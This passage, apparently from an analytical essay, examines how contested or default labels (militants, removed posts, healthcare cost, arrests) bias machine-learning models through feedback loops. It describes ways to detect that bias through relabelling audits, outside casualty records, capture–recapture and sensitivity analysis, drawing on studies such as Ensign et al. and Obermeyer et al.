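Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed the loop mathematically. Their simplest model has one police officer and two areas, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for each crime recorded in A and a black ball for each one in B. Each day someone draws a ball, sends the officer to that area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

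This model favours the police by assuming that the officer finds crime at its true rate in whichever area they visit. Even so, if two areas have the same crime rate, the model does not learn this. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, A's eventual share of the patrols is equally likely to be anything between 0% and 100%. If it starts with 609 red balls and 379 black ones, A's share will probably stay close to 62%. An imbalance in the old records therefore persists, however much new data the officer collects.

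If the rates differ, the area with more crime eventually receives all the patrols, even if the officer would find crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other. But if patrols started evenly split and the urn followed its average behaviour, the 11% area would receive 90% of patrols only after the other area's records had grown more than three-billion-fold. When the difference is small, the imbalance in the starting records matters much more in practice.

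The loop can speed up when the rates differ more and old records lose influence. Ensign and colleagues ran simulations with the Oakland data, giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day to imitate PredPol's limited memory. They compared the area with the most recorded incidents (609 of them) with two others.

| Comparison area | Incidents on record at the start | Estimated daily drug crimes, busiest area and comparison area | Correct share of patrols for busiest area | Share after feedback |
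|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-busiest area | 379 | 3.69 and 2.82 | 56.7% | 100% |
| Randomly chosen area | 7 | 3.69 and 2.36 | 61.0% | 100% |

These simulations used only crimes that police discovered on patrol. Residents also report crimes in places where no officer is present, and those reports reduce the effect. If both kinds of record have equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busiest area about 60% of patrols instead of 56.7%, and about 66% instead of 61.0%. Those errors are modest, but the calculation assumes that residents of every area report crime at its true rate, and they may not, particularly if they distrust the police.

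### The same loop for strikes and removed posts

The feedback loop would be worse for strikes than for policing if an army recorded unidentified dead men as militants by default. An officer who finds no crime adds none to the police data, but a strike on the wrong man could still add a "militant" to the army's records.

Suppose an army strikes 100 men selected by a classifier, of whom 20 are fighters and 80 are civilians. Investigators later prove that three of the men were civilians, and the army records the other 97 as militants. By the army's records, the classifier was 97% accurate. If the army adds these records to the training data, the next version will learn from 77 civilians labelled as militants. It will give higher scores to men who behave like those civilians, such as men who travel the same roads, and strikes on them will produce more of the same labels.

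In the urn model, let the two colours stand for two patterns of behaviour, and suppose 20% of men with one pattern and 60% of men with the other are fighters. If nearly every strike adds a "militant" label, both patterns appear almost equally successful, and the army would not learn which one better identifies fighters. It could keep striking mostly men with whichever pattern was more common in its original records, even if that pattern had the lower share of fighters.

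Content moderation could produce a similar loop. Suppose a classifier removes 900 posts, 600 of which are harmless, and 40 users appeal successfully. A company that counts the remaining 860 removals as violations would record a 96% success rate and add 560 harmless posts to its training data with the label "violating". In effect, the company would presume that a removed post broke the rules unless its author proved otherwise.

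Meta trains on reviewers' decisions and has not said that it also uses removals nobody reviewed. Human review should weaken the feedback loop but may not end it. If the classifier selects most of the posts that reviewers see, they will label few of the harmful posts it misses. Reviewers may also confirm the classifier's decisions only because both follow the same disputed rule.

### What breaks the loop

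An institution can break the loop by collecting labels for some cases the model did not select. In the urn model, an officer who picked an area at random each day would learn the true crime rates. A social media company could send reviewers a random sample of all posts, including those with low scores, without showing them the classifier's decisions.

To find out whether its labels were right, an army could ask independent investigators to examine a random sample of past strikes, and check some of the people whom the classifier had flagged but the army had not attacked. IEMed (2025) lists a lack of assessments after operations among the concerns about Israel's targeting tools. Without such assessments, the army may never correct the label of a person it targeted by mistake.

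If the institution cannot choose cases at random, it can sometimes adjust for how it chose them. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding a larger share of records from places that police visit more often. Suppose areas A and B have equal crime rates, but police make 90% of their visits to A and therefore record 900 crimes there and 100 in B. The method would randomly discard 90% of A's records and 10% of B's, leaving 90 for each. Giving records less weight the more often police visit the area serves the same purpose and keeps all the data.

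Ensign and colleagues tested the discarding method with PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated one-year runs. The predicted shares fluctuated around the correct values when the method was used, but varied widely and did not settle at those values without it. The method applies only to crimes that police discover, because residents' reports do not depend in the same way on where officers go. It also requires police to visit every area at least occasionally and to find crime there at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail if recorded rates do not follow the true ones.

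Recording who or what assigned each label, and on what evidence, would also help. Developers could then leave out removals that nobody had reviewed and deaths that an army had classified by default. They would still need evidence about those cases from other sources, since leaving out the unknown men did not help in the example of 100 deaths.

These measures correct for which cases an institution examines, but they do not change its definition. Reviewers who treat "shaheed" as praise will still apply that rule to a random sample of posts. If police record an offence in one area and ignore it in another, discarding some of their reports will not make the remaining labels comparable.

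## Detecting the bias by relabelling the same cases

A relabelling audit tests how much the definition itself matters. People label the same posts, deaths or defendants under two or more rival definitions, and the auditor compares the labels and the models trained on them.

### The steps of an audit

1. Obtain the institution's written rule and find out how staff apply it in practice.
2. List the rival definitions that serious parties to the dispute defend.
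3. Draw one sample of cases, with the underlying facts, and have people label all of it under each definition. "Cannot tell" must be a permitted answer.
4. Measure how often the labels differ, both overall and for each group of people affected.
5. Train the same kind of model, with the same inputs and settings, on each set of labels.
6. Compare whom each model flags.

The first step can be hard because an institution may have several versions of its rule. Berlin and Swanda, working at Cisco, started with a short public description of harassment, a detailed workbook for human reviewers and a prompt inside the software. The three contradicted each other on questions such as whether criticizing a public figure's professional performance was harassment. An auditor who read only the public description would have tested a rule that the reviewers weren't using.

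The second step excludes definitions that nobody holds, since an auditor could make any set of labels look unstable by inventing an absurd rival.

In the invented example of 100 deaths, the default rule and the named-only rule label 45 people differently. All 45 are men, so the choice of rule changes 53% of the men's labels and none of the women's or children's. Reporting only the overall figure of 45% would hide this difference between the groups.

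Models trained on the same labels can differ because training involves some randomness. The auditor should therefore also train several models on one set of labels to see how much the flagged group changes when the definition stays the same.

### A health programme that predicted cost

The best-documented comparison of this kind concerns the US model that used the cost of care as a proxy for medical need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) draws on the model's scores, its inputs and patients' later health records, all from a large academic hospital. Outsiders rarely get all three. The data covered 43,539 white patients and 6,079 Black patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of scores for extra care, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The model did not use race as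 an input.

At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

Testing the model against its own label, cost, would have shown almost no bias. Among patients with the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty made it harder for some Black patients to get care, and that distrust and doctors' biases also played a part.

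To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated a programme without the illness gap. They repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. But these swaps relied on illnesses recorded during the year the model was predicting, which would not have been available to any model when it made its predictions. The 46.5% therefore describes the size of the gap, and a model trained on a better label would not necessarily reach it.

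The researchers then trained three new models on different labels, using the same method each time and leaving out race. They trained on two-thirds of the data and tested on the rest. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
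| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but none did badly on the others. The racial make-up of the selected group varied much more, and the share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first model and the third. A hospital that compared only the models' predictive performance would have had little reason to notice this difference.

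Total cost was a poor label for finding the sickest patients but a reasonable one for saving money, which was also an aim of the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that such programmes mainly prevent medical crises, so even for saving money, avoidable cost might be a better label. Choosing patients by health, total cost or avoidable cost also assumes that those with the greatest needs will benefit most from extra care, and none of these labels measures that benefit.

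### What later work has confirmed and disputed

The model's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the cost label with one that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

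Optum, the company that sold the model, still called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. It said that cost was only one of many elements in selecting patients and that the doctor's expertise was the most important. The hospital's data give this defence little support. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. This difference was not statistically significant. Picking the patients with the most predicted illness within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%. Doctors at other hospitals may have corrected the scores more.

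Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) reject many other criticisms of medical algorithms, but they also accept that the cost label was biased, because Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, they examined seven algorithms and argued that unequal selection rates often reflect real differences in risk. Forcing the rates to be equal can then harm patients in every group, for example by giving some people cancer scans they don't need. So if the last step of the procedure shows a change in who is flagged, an auditor can conclude that the choice of label matters, but needs other evidence, such as the illness data in this case, to show that one label measures need better.

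Coots and colleagues also point out that a model trained on whether a doctor has ever diagnosed someone with diabetes will underestimate the risk in groups with less access to doctors. The illness label could have the same problem, because counts of chronic conditions also depend on diagnoses. If doctors missed more illness in Black patients, the true gap at equal scores was larger than 26.3%.

Another of their examples is the Framingham Risk Score, an early tool for deciding who should take drugs to prevent heart disease. It predicted coronary heart disease but not heart failure, which was more common among Black people. Someone who later developed only heart failure would have counted as not having the outcome, even if every diagnosis was correct. The more recent PREVENT equations include heart failure. Relabelling the same patients with heart failure included would show whose risk the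 narrower definition missed.

In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) tested a quicker way to compare labels. Their method estimates how much data a model needs to learn the patterns in each group of patients. They applied it to 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half white, with the same three labels that Obermeyer and colleagues had used. When total cost determined who was high-risk, the model needed about 39% more data for one racial group of high-risk patients than for the other (a difference of 0.47 on a base-2 logarithmic scale). When chronic conditions determined it, the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The method could help auditors screen labels with a small sample, but similar estimates for the two groups are not enough to show that a label measures need.

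*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional test of validity as a label. This is true if the test compares predicted costs with actual costs. However, Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores with a second measure of the same construct, which is also a fairly conventional method.

### Models for several targets at once

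Developers do not have to choose a single label. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, used a synthetic version of the hospital's data to study models that combine several. They trained one model each for total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions, put the predictions on a common scale, and calculated a weighted average:

score = *w*₁ · cost + *w*₂ · avoidable cost + *w*₃ · chronic conditions.

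The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Giving one label a weight of 1 reproduces the model trained on that label alone. The researchers searched for the weights that would select the most Black patients, and found 0.05 for cost, 0 for avoidable cost and 0.95 for chronic conditions. The resulting model still captured a reasonable share of each outcome. But the search was not designed to find the weights that best measure need, so the result does not show that these do.

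An auditor can also use the method to find out whose selection depends on the weights. Watson-Daniels and colleagues calculated an "ambiguity" score, based on how many selections could be reversed by switching to another acceptable model. The score was between about 1% and slightly over 2% among models that predicted a single label almost equally well. Changing the weights on the three labels raised it to nearly 5%. The choice of label therefore mattered more than the choice among similarly accurate models.

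Some patients were selected however the three labels were weighted. When the programme had room for 10% of patients, these "stable" cases made up more than half of those selected. A hospital could select them with more confidence and look more closely at the others. But a case is stable only relative to these three labels. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may have low costs and few recorded illnesses, and so might not be selected under any combination of them.

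Many development teams already have what they need to compare different labels on the same cases. The 15 data scientists interviewed for *Measurement as Bricolage* often replaced one target variable with another or combined several into one. They considered validity, but also whether a target was simple, predictable, usable in other settings and required few resources. A team might therefore drop a label because a model predicts it poorly, without checking how the replacement changes who is selected. Keeping the discarded models and comparing whom they flag would add little work.

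### Vague rules and rival rules

Labels can differ for reasons other than the definition used, such as a vague rule, a missing fact or a careless labeller. To separate these causes, the auditor should have several people label each case under each definition, and assign people to definitions at random. If an agency's staff apply the agency's definition while academics apply the rival one, nobody can tell whether the definitions or the people caused the difference.

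For a single case, let *p*ₖ be the share of labellers who give answer *k* under the first definition, and *q*ₖ the share who give it under the second. Two randomly chosen labellers disagree with probability

- 1 − Σ*p*ₖ² if both use the first definition,
- 1 − Σ*q*ₖ² if both use the second,
- 1 − Σ*p*ₖ*q*ₖ if each uses a different one.

Averaging the first two probabilities gives the ordinary disagreement between people who share a rule. Subtracting that average from the third leaves

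½ Σ(*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)².

This excess is the part of the disagreement that comes from changing the definition. It is 0 if the answers split the same way under both definitions, however much the labellers disagree with each other. It is 1 if all labellers give one answer under the first definition and all give a different answer under the second.

Here is how it would work for some hypothetical reports of attacks, labelled under the definitions of terrorism by Weinberg and Schmid.

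| Report | Answers under Weinberg | Answers under Schmid | Disagreement within a definition | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim is a general | All "terrorism" | All "not terrorism" | 0 | 1 |
| Attackers' motive is unclear | Evenly split | Evenly split | 0.5 | 0 |
| Victim is unidentified, two answers allowed | All "terrorism" | Evenly split | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Victim is unidentified, "cannot tell" allowed | All "terrorism" | All "cannot tell" | 0 | 1 |

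The last two rows describe the same report. With only two answers available, the labellers using Schmid's definition have to guess, and they look careless. With "cannot tell" available, they all agree, and the auditor can see that Schmid's definition requires a fact that Weinberg's does not. (Comparing definition sensitivity with the paraphrase floor serves a similar purpose for prompted language models.)

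Disagreement among labellers applying the same definition can also help an institution improve the definition's wording. When language models disagree about how to label a conversation, Berlin and Swanda trace the disagreement to a particular passage in the definition and have a person approve a clarification. They use models from different companies because models from one family may share biases and agree even when the text is ambiguous.

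Some disagreements come from plain mistakes. Berlin and Swanda examined 91 cases in which most human annotators disagreed with most models about a user's intent. They found that annotators had often filed a conversation under a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, without considering whether it also met the definition of non-violent crime. Those labels were wrong under Cisco's own rule, so better annotator training could have prevented them.

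### Why a majority vote can hide the dispute

Most training datasets store one label per case even when several people labelled it. Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, explains that majority voting became the standard way to choose that label because annotation platforms were designed to produce single answers. Training on the full distribution of answers requires only a small change to the software.

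Sirotkina distinguishes disagreement that better design can reduce from disagreement that reflects who the annotators are. The first kind comes from overlapping categories, poor material, restrictive instructions or differences in skill. The second is related to traits such as party, race or gender, and Sirotkina treats it as a genuine difference in judgement. Many cases involve both kinds.

Researchers who keep such disagreement call their approach perspectivism. In its weak form, developers give some annotators more weight than others but still produce one label. In its strong form, they keep every answer and train the model to predict how the answers will split, or what each group will say. Sirotkina considers the weak form suitable for factual questions and the strong form for evaluative ones. Sirotkina's model, trained on about 82,000 ratings of political images by 5,575 US adults, predicts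 which groups will view a new image more favourably.

Contested institutional categories often combine a question of fact with a question of definition. Whether a dead man is labelled a militant, for example, may depend on whether he carried a rifle and whether the definition counts that as enough. Since the first question is factual, it would be a mistake to keep a wrong answer to it as a "perspective".

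Suppose 60 of 100 annotators say that a post praises terrorism. A majority vote gives the post the same label as a unanimous decision would. Storing "60%" keeps more information, but a dispute over the definition can then look like doubt about the facts, as it can when labels from two agencies are pooled. The dataset should therefore also record which definition each annotator used.

Even a full record of disagreement can miss a dispute if all the annotators come from one institution. Reviewers who all followed Meta's old "shaheed" rule, for example, would have shown no disagreement. Sirotkina similarly points out that majority voting favours whichever group is best represented among the annotators. An audit therefore needs a rival definition from outside the institution, or at least from another part of it, as with the two Israeli counts of militants killed in Gaza.

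### When no labeller can know the answer

Schoeffer and colleagues did something close to a relabelling audit when they compared ten ways of labelling comatose patients. The ten models' AUCs on patients with known outcomes were all between 0.921 and 0.927. They then applied a cutoff of a 1% chance of recovery, which doctors often use when deciding whether to continue life support. Depending on the model, between 0.6% and 52.0% of the patients with unknown outcomes fell at or below it. The highest figure came from the default rule that recorded all of these patients as "no recovery", and the lowest came from using the most optimistic of three experts' estimates for each patient.

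The models also ranked patients differently. For 74 patients, at least one model placed them in the bottom third for chance of recovery while another placed them in the top third. Raising or lowering all of a model's predictions could not remove that disagreement.

The 2026 follow-up, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, used data on 2,497 patients, of whom 1,429 had unknown outcomes. It found that making its model agree more closely with experts about the unknown cases generally made the model less accurate on the known ones. A team that tested only on known cases would therefore tend to reject the models that best matched the experts. Those models were not necessarily better, because the experts were estimating what would have happened under treatment the patients never received. The experts' disagreements may reflect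 real uncertainty, which more careful labelling would not remove.

### Missing facts and the choice of definition

Relabelling requires the facts behind each label, and institutions often withhold or delete those facts. Outsiders could not relabel the deaths in ODNI's count, the posts that Meta removed or the videos behind GIFCT's hashes.

An auditor who has usable facts for only some cases can still calculate limits on the share of all labels that would change under the rival definition. If *m* is the share of cases without usable facts, and *d* is the share of the remaining cases whose label changes, the overall share lies between (1 − *m*)*d* and (1 − *m*)*d* + *m*. For example, if 40% of cases lack usable facts and 10% of the rest change, the overall share is between 6% and 46%. A narrower estimate would require assuming that the missing cases resemble the others, which is doubtful if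 the institution deleted files or made them secret because of what they contained.

Even with complete records, an audit can measure how much the choice of definition matters, but it can't determine which definition is right. In the health programme, people who agreed that the aim was to help the sickest patients could use the illness data to choose between labels. The people disputing the boat strikes share no such aim, so an audit could show them only how many labels depend on their disagreement.

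## Detecting the bias with outside evidence

Sometimes an auditor can't relabel cases because the institution withholds its files or never learned the deciding facts. Other people may know them. A dead man's relatives may know whether he fought, and people tell survey researchers about offences the police never heard of. Such evidence can show how far an institution's labels differ from what happened, though usually as a range rather than a single figure.

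### Forty-five unidentified men

An auditor can calculate the widest possible range for the civilian share before collecting any evidence. In the invented example of 100 deaths, the dead included 15 known civilians and 45 unidentified men. If *k* of those men fought, the civilian share is (60 − *k*)%, so it must lie between 15% (the default rule's figure) and 60% (the named-only rule's figure).

Suppose investigators choose 9 of the 45 men at random, interview relatives and neighbours, and establish that 4 were fighters. The same proportion of all 45 would be 20 fighters, which puts the estimated civilian share at 40%. This estimate is imprecise because the sample is small. If only 7 of the 45 had fought, a random nine would include four or more fighters about 2% of the time, so 7 is an unlikely value for *k*. Ruling out unlikely values at both ends leaves a 95% confidence interval of 8 to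 34 fighters, or a civilian share between 26% and 52%. If investigators identified 18 men and found 8 fighters, the interval for the civilian share would narrow to between 32% and 48%.

The same nine men can be used to test the classifier trained on the default rule. It calls all 45 men militants, so its estimated accuracy is 75%, with an interval from 63% to 89%. Even the top of that interval is well below the 100% it scored on the army's labels.

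All of this assumes that the nine identified people were a random sample of the 45. In practice, investigators identify the people they can. Without any assumption about selection, they know only that the 45 included at least four fighters and five civilians, which puts the civilian share between 20% and 56%. They can also test specific assumptions. If civilians were twice as easy to identify as fighters, perhaps because their families were more willing to talk, the same result would imply about 28 fighters among the 45 and a civilian share of 32%. If fighters were twice as easy to identify, because armed groups publish the names of their dead, it would imply about 13 fighters and a share of 47%.

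### How independent recorders count

Few investigators can draw a random sample in a war zone, so most outside evidence about strikes comes from casualty recorders, organisations that collect public reports of each attack and estimate who died. Recorders also need rules for classifying people whose status is unclear.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Our methodology* describes how its reporters tracked covert US attacks from 2010 to 2020, using press reports, leaked documents, court evidence and some field investigations. If sources conflicted over whether civilians had died, or only one source reported civilian deaths, the Bureau recorded a range from zero to the highest number reported. It kept no tally of "militants", partly because the word has no accepted legal definition. Fewer than a third of the more than 3,000 people reportedly killed had been named. The Bureau's reporters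 tried to identify more of those killed in Pakistan, and had found more than 550 names when they published *Naming the Dead*.

Airwars, a British monitoring group, also searches local social media, including pages that commemorate the dead. Under its *Methodology*, a claim of civilian harm is "fair" if it has two or more credible sources and there was a likely or confirmed strike nearby. A claim is "weak" if it has a single source, "contested" if sources disagree about who was responsible or whether civilians were harmed, and "confirmed" only if the attacking force has accepted responsibility. Using only confirmed incidents would therefore mean relying on the military's own admissions again. In Yemen, it would have produced a count of 13 civilian deaths since 2017 instead of Airwars' minimum of 78, according to Zahn, Alspektor and Varghese (2023).

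The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish university project, gives low, best and high estimates of deaths for each violent event. It has a separate column for deaths of people whose status is unknown (Högbladh, 2026, *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook*). AOAV assumes that casualties are civilians unless a report states or implies otherwise, the reverse of the rule that the Times attributed to US officials. The Yemen Data Project records the lowest reported civilian toll unless human rights groups on the ground have verified a figure.

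These rules could produce very different records of the same 100 deaths. Suppose one local report called the 45 unidentified men civilians and the other reports gave no status for them. AOAV's rule would give 60 civilians, the Bureau's 15 to 60, and the Yemen Data Project's 15. UCDP would probably record 15 civilians and 45 people of unknown status. Only UCDP's entry would preserve the number of undecided cases.

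Recorders also need defaults for other facts. When the US military announced "strikes" in Syria without giving a number, Airwars usually counted two, as Zahn and colleagues' figures show. If a report gives one death toll for several towns, UCDP divides the deaths as evenly as possible among the towns.

An outside count may also be less independent than it looks. The Bureau classed most of the dead as "alleged militants", often on the word of officials or journalists. If the officials were using a default rule, the press carried their labels into the outside record. Columbia Law School researchers warned against relying too heavily on such tallies of drone strikes, whose most common source was news reports. The problem gets worse if a recorder accepts whatever most sources say, because ten newspapers repeating the same official would then outweigh one witness. Every Casualty Counts' *Rules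 that casualty recorders apply to assigning status* lists following the majority of sources as one common practice.

Field research can correct some of this bias. The Bureau found that researchers who visited the area often identified civilians in strikes where the first reports had mentioned only "people" or "tribesmen". In parts of Somalia controlled by the armed group al-Shabaab, however, so little information gets out that Airwars finds it very hard to judge who was a civilian.

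### Deaths that appear on no list

Researchers can sometimes compare lists of the dead to estimate how many deaths nobody reported. This method is called capture–recapture because ecologists use it to count animals. Suppose a hospital lists 60 dead people, a human rights group lists 50, and 30 names appear on both. The hospital recorded 30 of the group's 50 names, or 60%. If it also recorded 60% of all deaths, its 60 names imply 100 deaths in total. The two lists contain 80 different people, so about 20 deaths appear on neither.

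In general, for lists of *n*₁ and *n*₂ names with *m* in common, the estimated total is

*n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

The estimate assumes that appearing on one list does not make a person more or less likely to appear on the other. If both organisations had copied names from the same Facebook pages and 40 names appeared on both lists, the formula would give only 75 deaths. Spelling differences cause the opposite error. If clerks failed to match 6 of the 30 shared names, the estimate would rise to 125.

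The first problem arose in *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan*, a study of protest deaths, because two of its lists, from the Sudan Doctors' Union and a project called "Lest We Forget", both drew on social media. With a third list, the researchers could model connections between the lists, but only for deaths up to 28 February 2019. All the lists might also have missed deaths in small towns, and comparing them would not reveal that. Researchers have also applied the method to deaths from injuries in the first nine months of the war in Gaza, according to *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation*.

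Capture–recapture estimates how many people died, but not how many were fighters. It can also be badly wrong when the lists cover different kinds of people. Two lists of 40 names with 4 in common would give an estimate of 400 deaths, even if the overlap was small only because an army had listed fighters and journalists had listed civilians.

### Offences without an arrest

For criminal risk assessment, the missing events are offences that never led to an arrest, and surveys can help estimate them. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to re-examine four risk scores: two from the PSA, one from a Virginia pretrial tool and one from a British reconviction scale.

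They first did what an evaluator with only arrest data would do. They calculated scores for 10,000 people from court records in Harris County, Texas, covering 1992 to 2012. They then compared Black and White people of the same sex and age group who had similar numbers of arrests for each type of offence. The average difference in scores was small, between 0.5% and 2.8% of each scale's range.

Zilka and colleagues next estimated the number of offences behind the arrests. They used two national surveys to estimate the chance of arrest for each offence by age, sex and race. In one, people report whether they have used or sold drugs or driven while drunk, and whether police arrested them. In the other, crime victims describe the offender and report whether an arrest followed. Dividing the number of arrests by the chance of arrest gives the number of offences, so 20 arrests at a 10% chance imply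 200 offences.

People who have never been arrested, and so are not in the county's records, committed some of those offences. If people with arrest records committed 80% of the 200, they committed 160, and 140 of those did not lead to an arrest. The researchers distributed these hidden offences at random within each demographic group, giving more to people with more arrests for the same offence. They then repeated the comparison, matching people by their arrests and hidden offences combined.

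| Risk score | Black–White gap, similar arrests | Black–White gap, similar estimated offences |
|---|---|---|
| PSA, new arrest | 1.1% | 7.1% |
| PSA, new violent arrest | 0.9% | 4.7% |
| British reconviction scale | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Virginia pretrial tool | 2.8% | 10.7% |

The gaps are percentages of each scale's range, so 7.1% is about a third of a point on the PSA's six-point scale. The gaps grew because the estimated chance of arrest was generally higher for Black people. A Black man who has committed the same offences as a White man therefore tends to have more arrests on record and a higher score.

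The arrest rates used in the calculation determine the direction of the change, so the study mainly contributes an estimate of its size. That estimate is rough. The surveys are national, whereas the court records come from one county. The surveys also miss some people, including those in jail, and people may lie about their own offences. For Hispanic people, the victim survey was too small to give reliable arrest rates. Nobody knows who committed the hidden offences, so the method can test a tool's average scores but cannot correct any one defendant's label.

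### A racial gap in COMPAS scores

Researchers without outside evidence must rely more on assumptions about which people are comparable. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) estimated that being Black raised a person's COMPAS score by 12.42% to 19.01% compared with otherwise similar people. They applied five statistical methods to ProPublica's data. One gave more weight to people from underrepresented groups, three matched each Black person with similar people of other races, and the last used a causal forest, a machine-learning method.

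The estimate depends on what "otherwise similar" means. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that they controlled for characteristics such as criminal history, socioeconomic status and location. But their table of variables includes sex, year of birth, marital status, language, the agency that made the assessment, and whether the person was in jail or on probation, and it omits earlier arrests, current charge and income. Two single men of the same age who were in jail awaiting trial could count as similar even if one had ten earlier arrests and the other had none.

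COMPAS does not ask about race, so two people with identical answers and records would get the same score. Any gap that remains after matching must therefore come from information the matching left out. Suppose each earlier arrest raised a score by 5%. If the Black people in the matched groups averaged 2.5 more arrests than the others, that alone would produce a gap of 12.5%. An average difference of 3.8 arrests would account for the highest estimate.

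The table also includes the recommended level of supervision, which could push the estimate the other way. That level presumably depends partly on the score, so matching people on it would hide some of the gap. The range of 12.42% to 19.01% reflects the choice of statistical method, and the true uncertainty is much wider.

Adding earlier arrests to the comparison also would not settle whether COMPAS is fair. Zilka and colleagues' results suggest that the gap might shrink only because the arrest records already reflected differences in policing. Researchers would need evidence about offending to find out.

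Another of Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's results does not depend on comparing similar people. In the original data, Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high-risk score. When the researchers trained a simple model to reproduce those scores, it rated Black people high-risk 2.66 times as often as others. Yes-or-no predictions can exaggerate a difference like this. The classifier trained on the true labels for the 100 deaths also did so when it called every man a militant.

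### How wrong the labels would have to be

When nobody can measure the errors in a set of labels, an auditor can still calculate how large they would have to be to overturn a conclusion. This is called a sensitivity analysis, and its result depends on the conclusion being tested as well as the data.

An army might claim that most of the 100 dead were fighters. This is true if at least 11 of the 45 unidentified men fought. A stronger claim, that civilians were less than a quarter of the dead, requires at least 36. The random sample of nine men gave an interval of 8 to 34 fighters, which is enough to reject the stronger claim but not quite enough to establish the weaker one. If the nine were not a random sample, the auditor can calculate how biased their selection would have to be for the best estimate of the civilian share to reach 50%. Fighters would have to be 2.8 times as easy to identify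 as civilians.

The same reasoning applies to ProPublica's COMPAS data, in which 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were re-arrested. Assuming that police re-arrested only people who had committed new offences, the two groups would have reoffended at the same rate if black reoffenders were 1.31 times (51/39) as likely to be caught as white ones. For example, if police caught 80% of black reoffenders and 61% of white ones, about 64% of each group had reoffended. If that ratio were higher, white defendants would have reoffended at a higher rate than black defendants.

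Differences of that size do occur, although for some violent crimes police are more likely to arrest white offenders. The re-arrest figures alone therefore can't show which group reoffended more. Using them to show this requires arguing that the ratio in Broward County was below 1.31.

Zilka and colleagues tested their own assumptions in a similar way. They varied the share of offences committed by people with arrest records, and how strongly past arrests predicted hidden offences, and the gap between Black and White people remained fairly stable. They also multiplied the estimated arrest rates for Black people by two, three and five, and the gap for the PSA's new-arrest score rose from 7.1% to as much as 14.2%. They did not try smaller differences in arrest rates, because their aim was to illustrate the potential harm, so the tests do not show how far the difference could shrink before the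 extra gap disappeared.

### Outside sources have gaps too

An institution can object, often correctly, that outsiders also use disputed definitions and miss cases. UCDP states that its definition of "civilian" differs from the one in international law, and the definition excludes government officials such as members of parliament and local councillors. An army and UCDP might therefore disagree about whether a dead councillor was a civilian without either making an error. An auditor has to convert both counts to one definition before treating the remaining difference as evidence of factual error.

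UCDP's staff also think their figures are too low. In *The underreported death toll of wars*, Vesco, Randahl and colleagues (2024) used the judgements of UCDP's own coders to estimate how far the true number of deaths might differ from the recorded one. The coders' answers implied that the true toll was on average about 100% higher for an event with one recorded death and about 30% higher for an event with 100. These are expert opinions about events UCDP already knew of, so they do not cover attacks missing from the data.

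Two imperfect sources can be better than one if they have different errors. Vesco and colleagues cite a comparison of records from Iraq, in which journalists tended to miss small incidents but were more likely than the military to report violence involving civilians. Military sources mostly recorded dead combatants. A researcher with both sets of records would know more about both civilians and combatants. Another study they cite, on the war in Ukraine, found that Russia under-reported its own deaths by 30% and that both sides exaggerated the enemy's losses. The true number of Russian deaths is therefore probably between Russia's figure and Ukraine's.

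Suppose, in the example of the 100 deaths, that families provide convincing evidence that 12 of the 45 unidentified men were civilians, and an armed group's announcements identify 14 others as its fighters. The possible range for the civilian share then narrows from 15%–60% to 27%–46%. Families may conceal that a relative fought, and an armed group may claim a dead civilian as a member, so the auditor should check each source against the other. If a family says a man was a civilian and the group says he was a fighter, at least one of them is wrong or they define a fighter differently.

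The auditor should publish the whole range, along with the assumptions behind it. Even a careful recorder like the Bureau used only minimum figures in its charts, though it had collected maximums too. UCDP publishes low and high estimates, but Vesco and colleagues warn that these are not confidence bounds, because they reflect what the sources reported, not how wrong the sources might be.

Not every source belongs in the range. The Bureau investigated reports of US drone strikes in Somalia from Press TV, an Iranian broadcaster, and concluded that they were not credible. It recorded those claims separately and left them out of its casualty counts.

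## Detecting the bias by testing the model's responses

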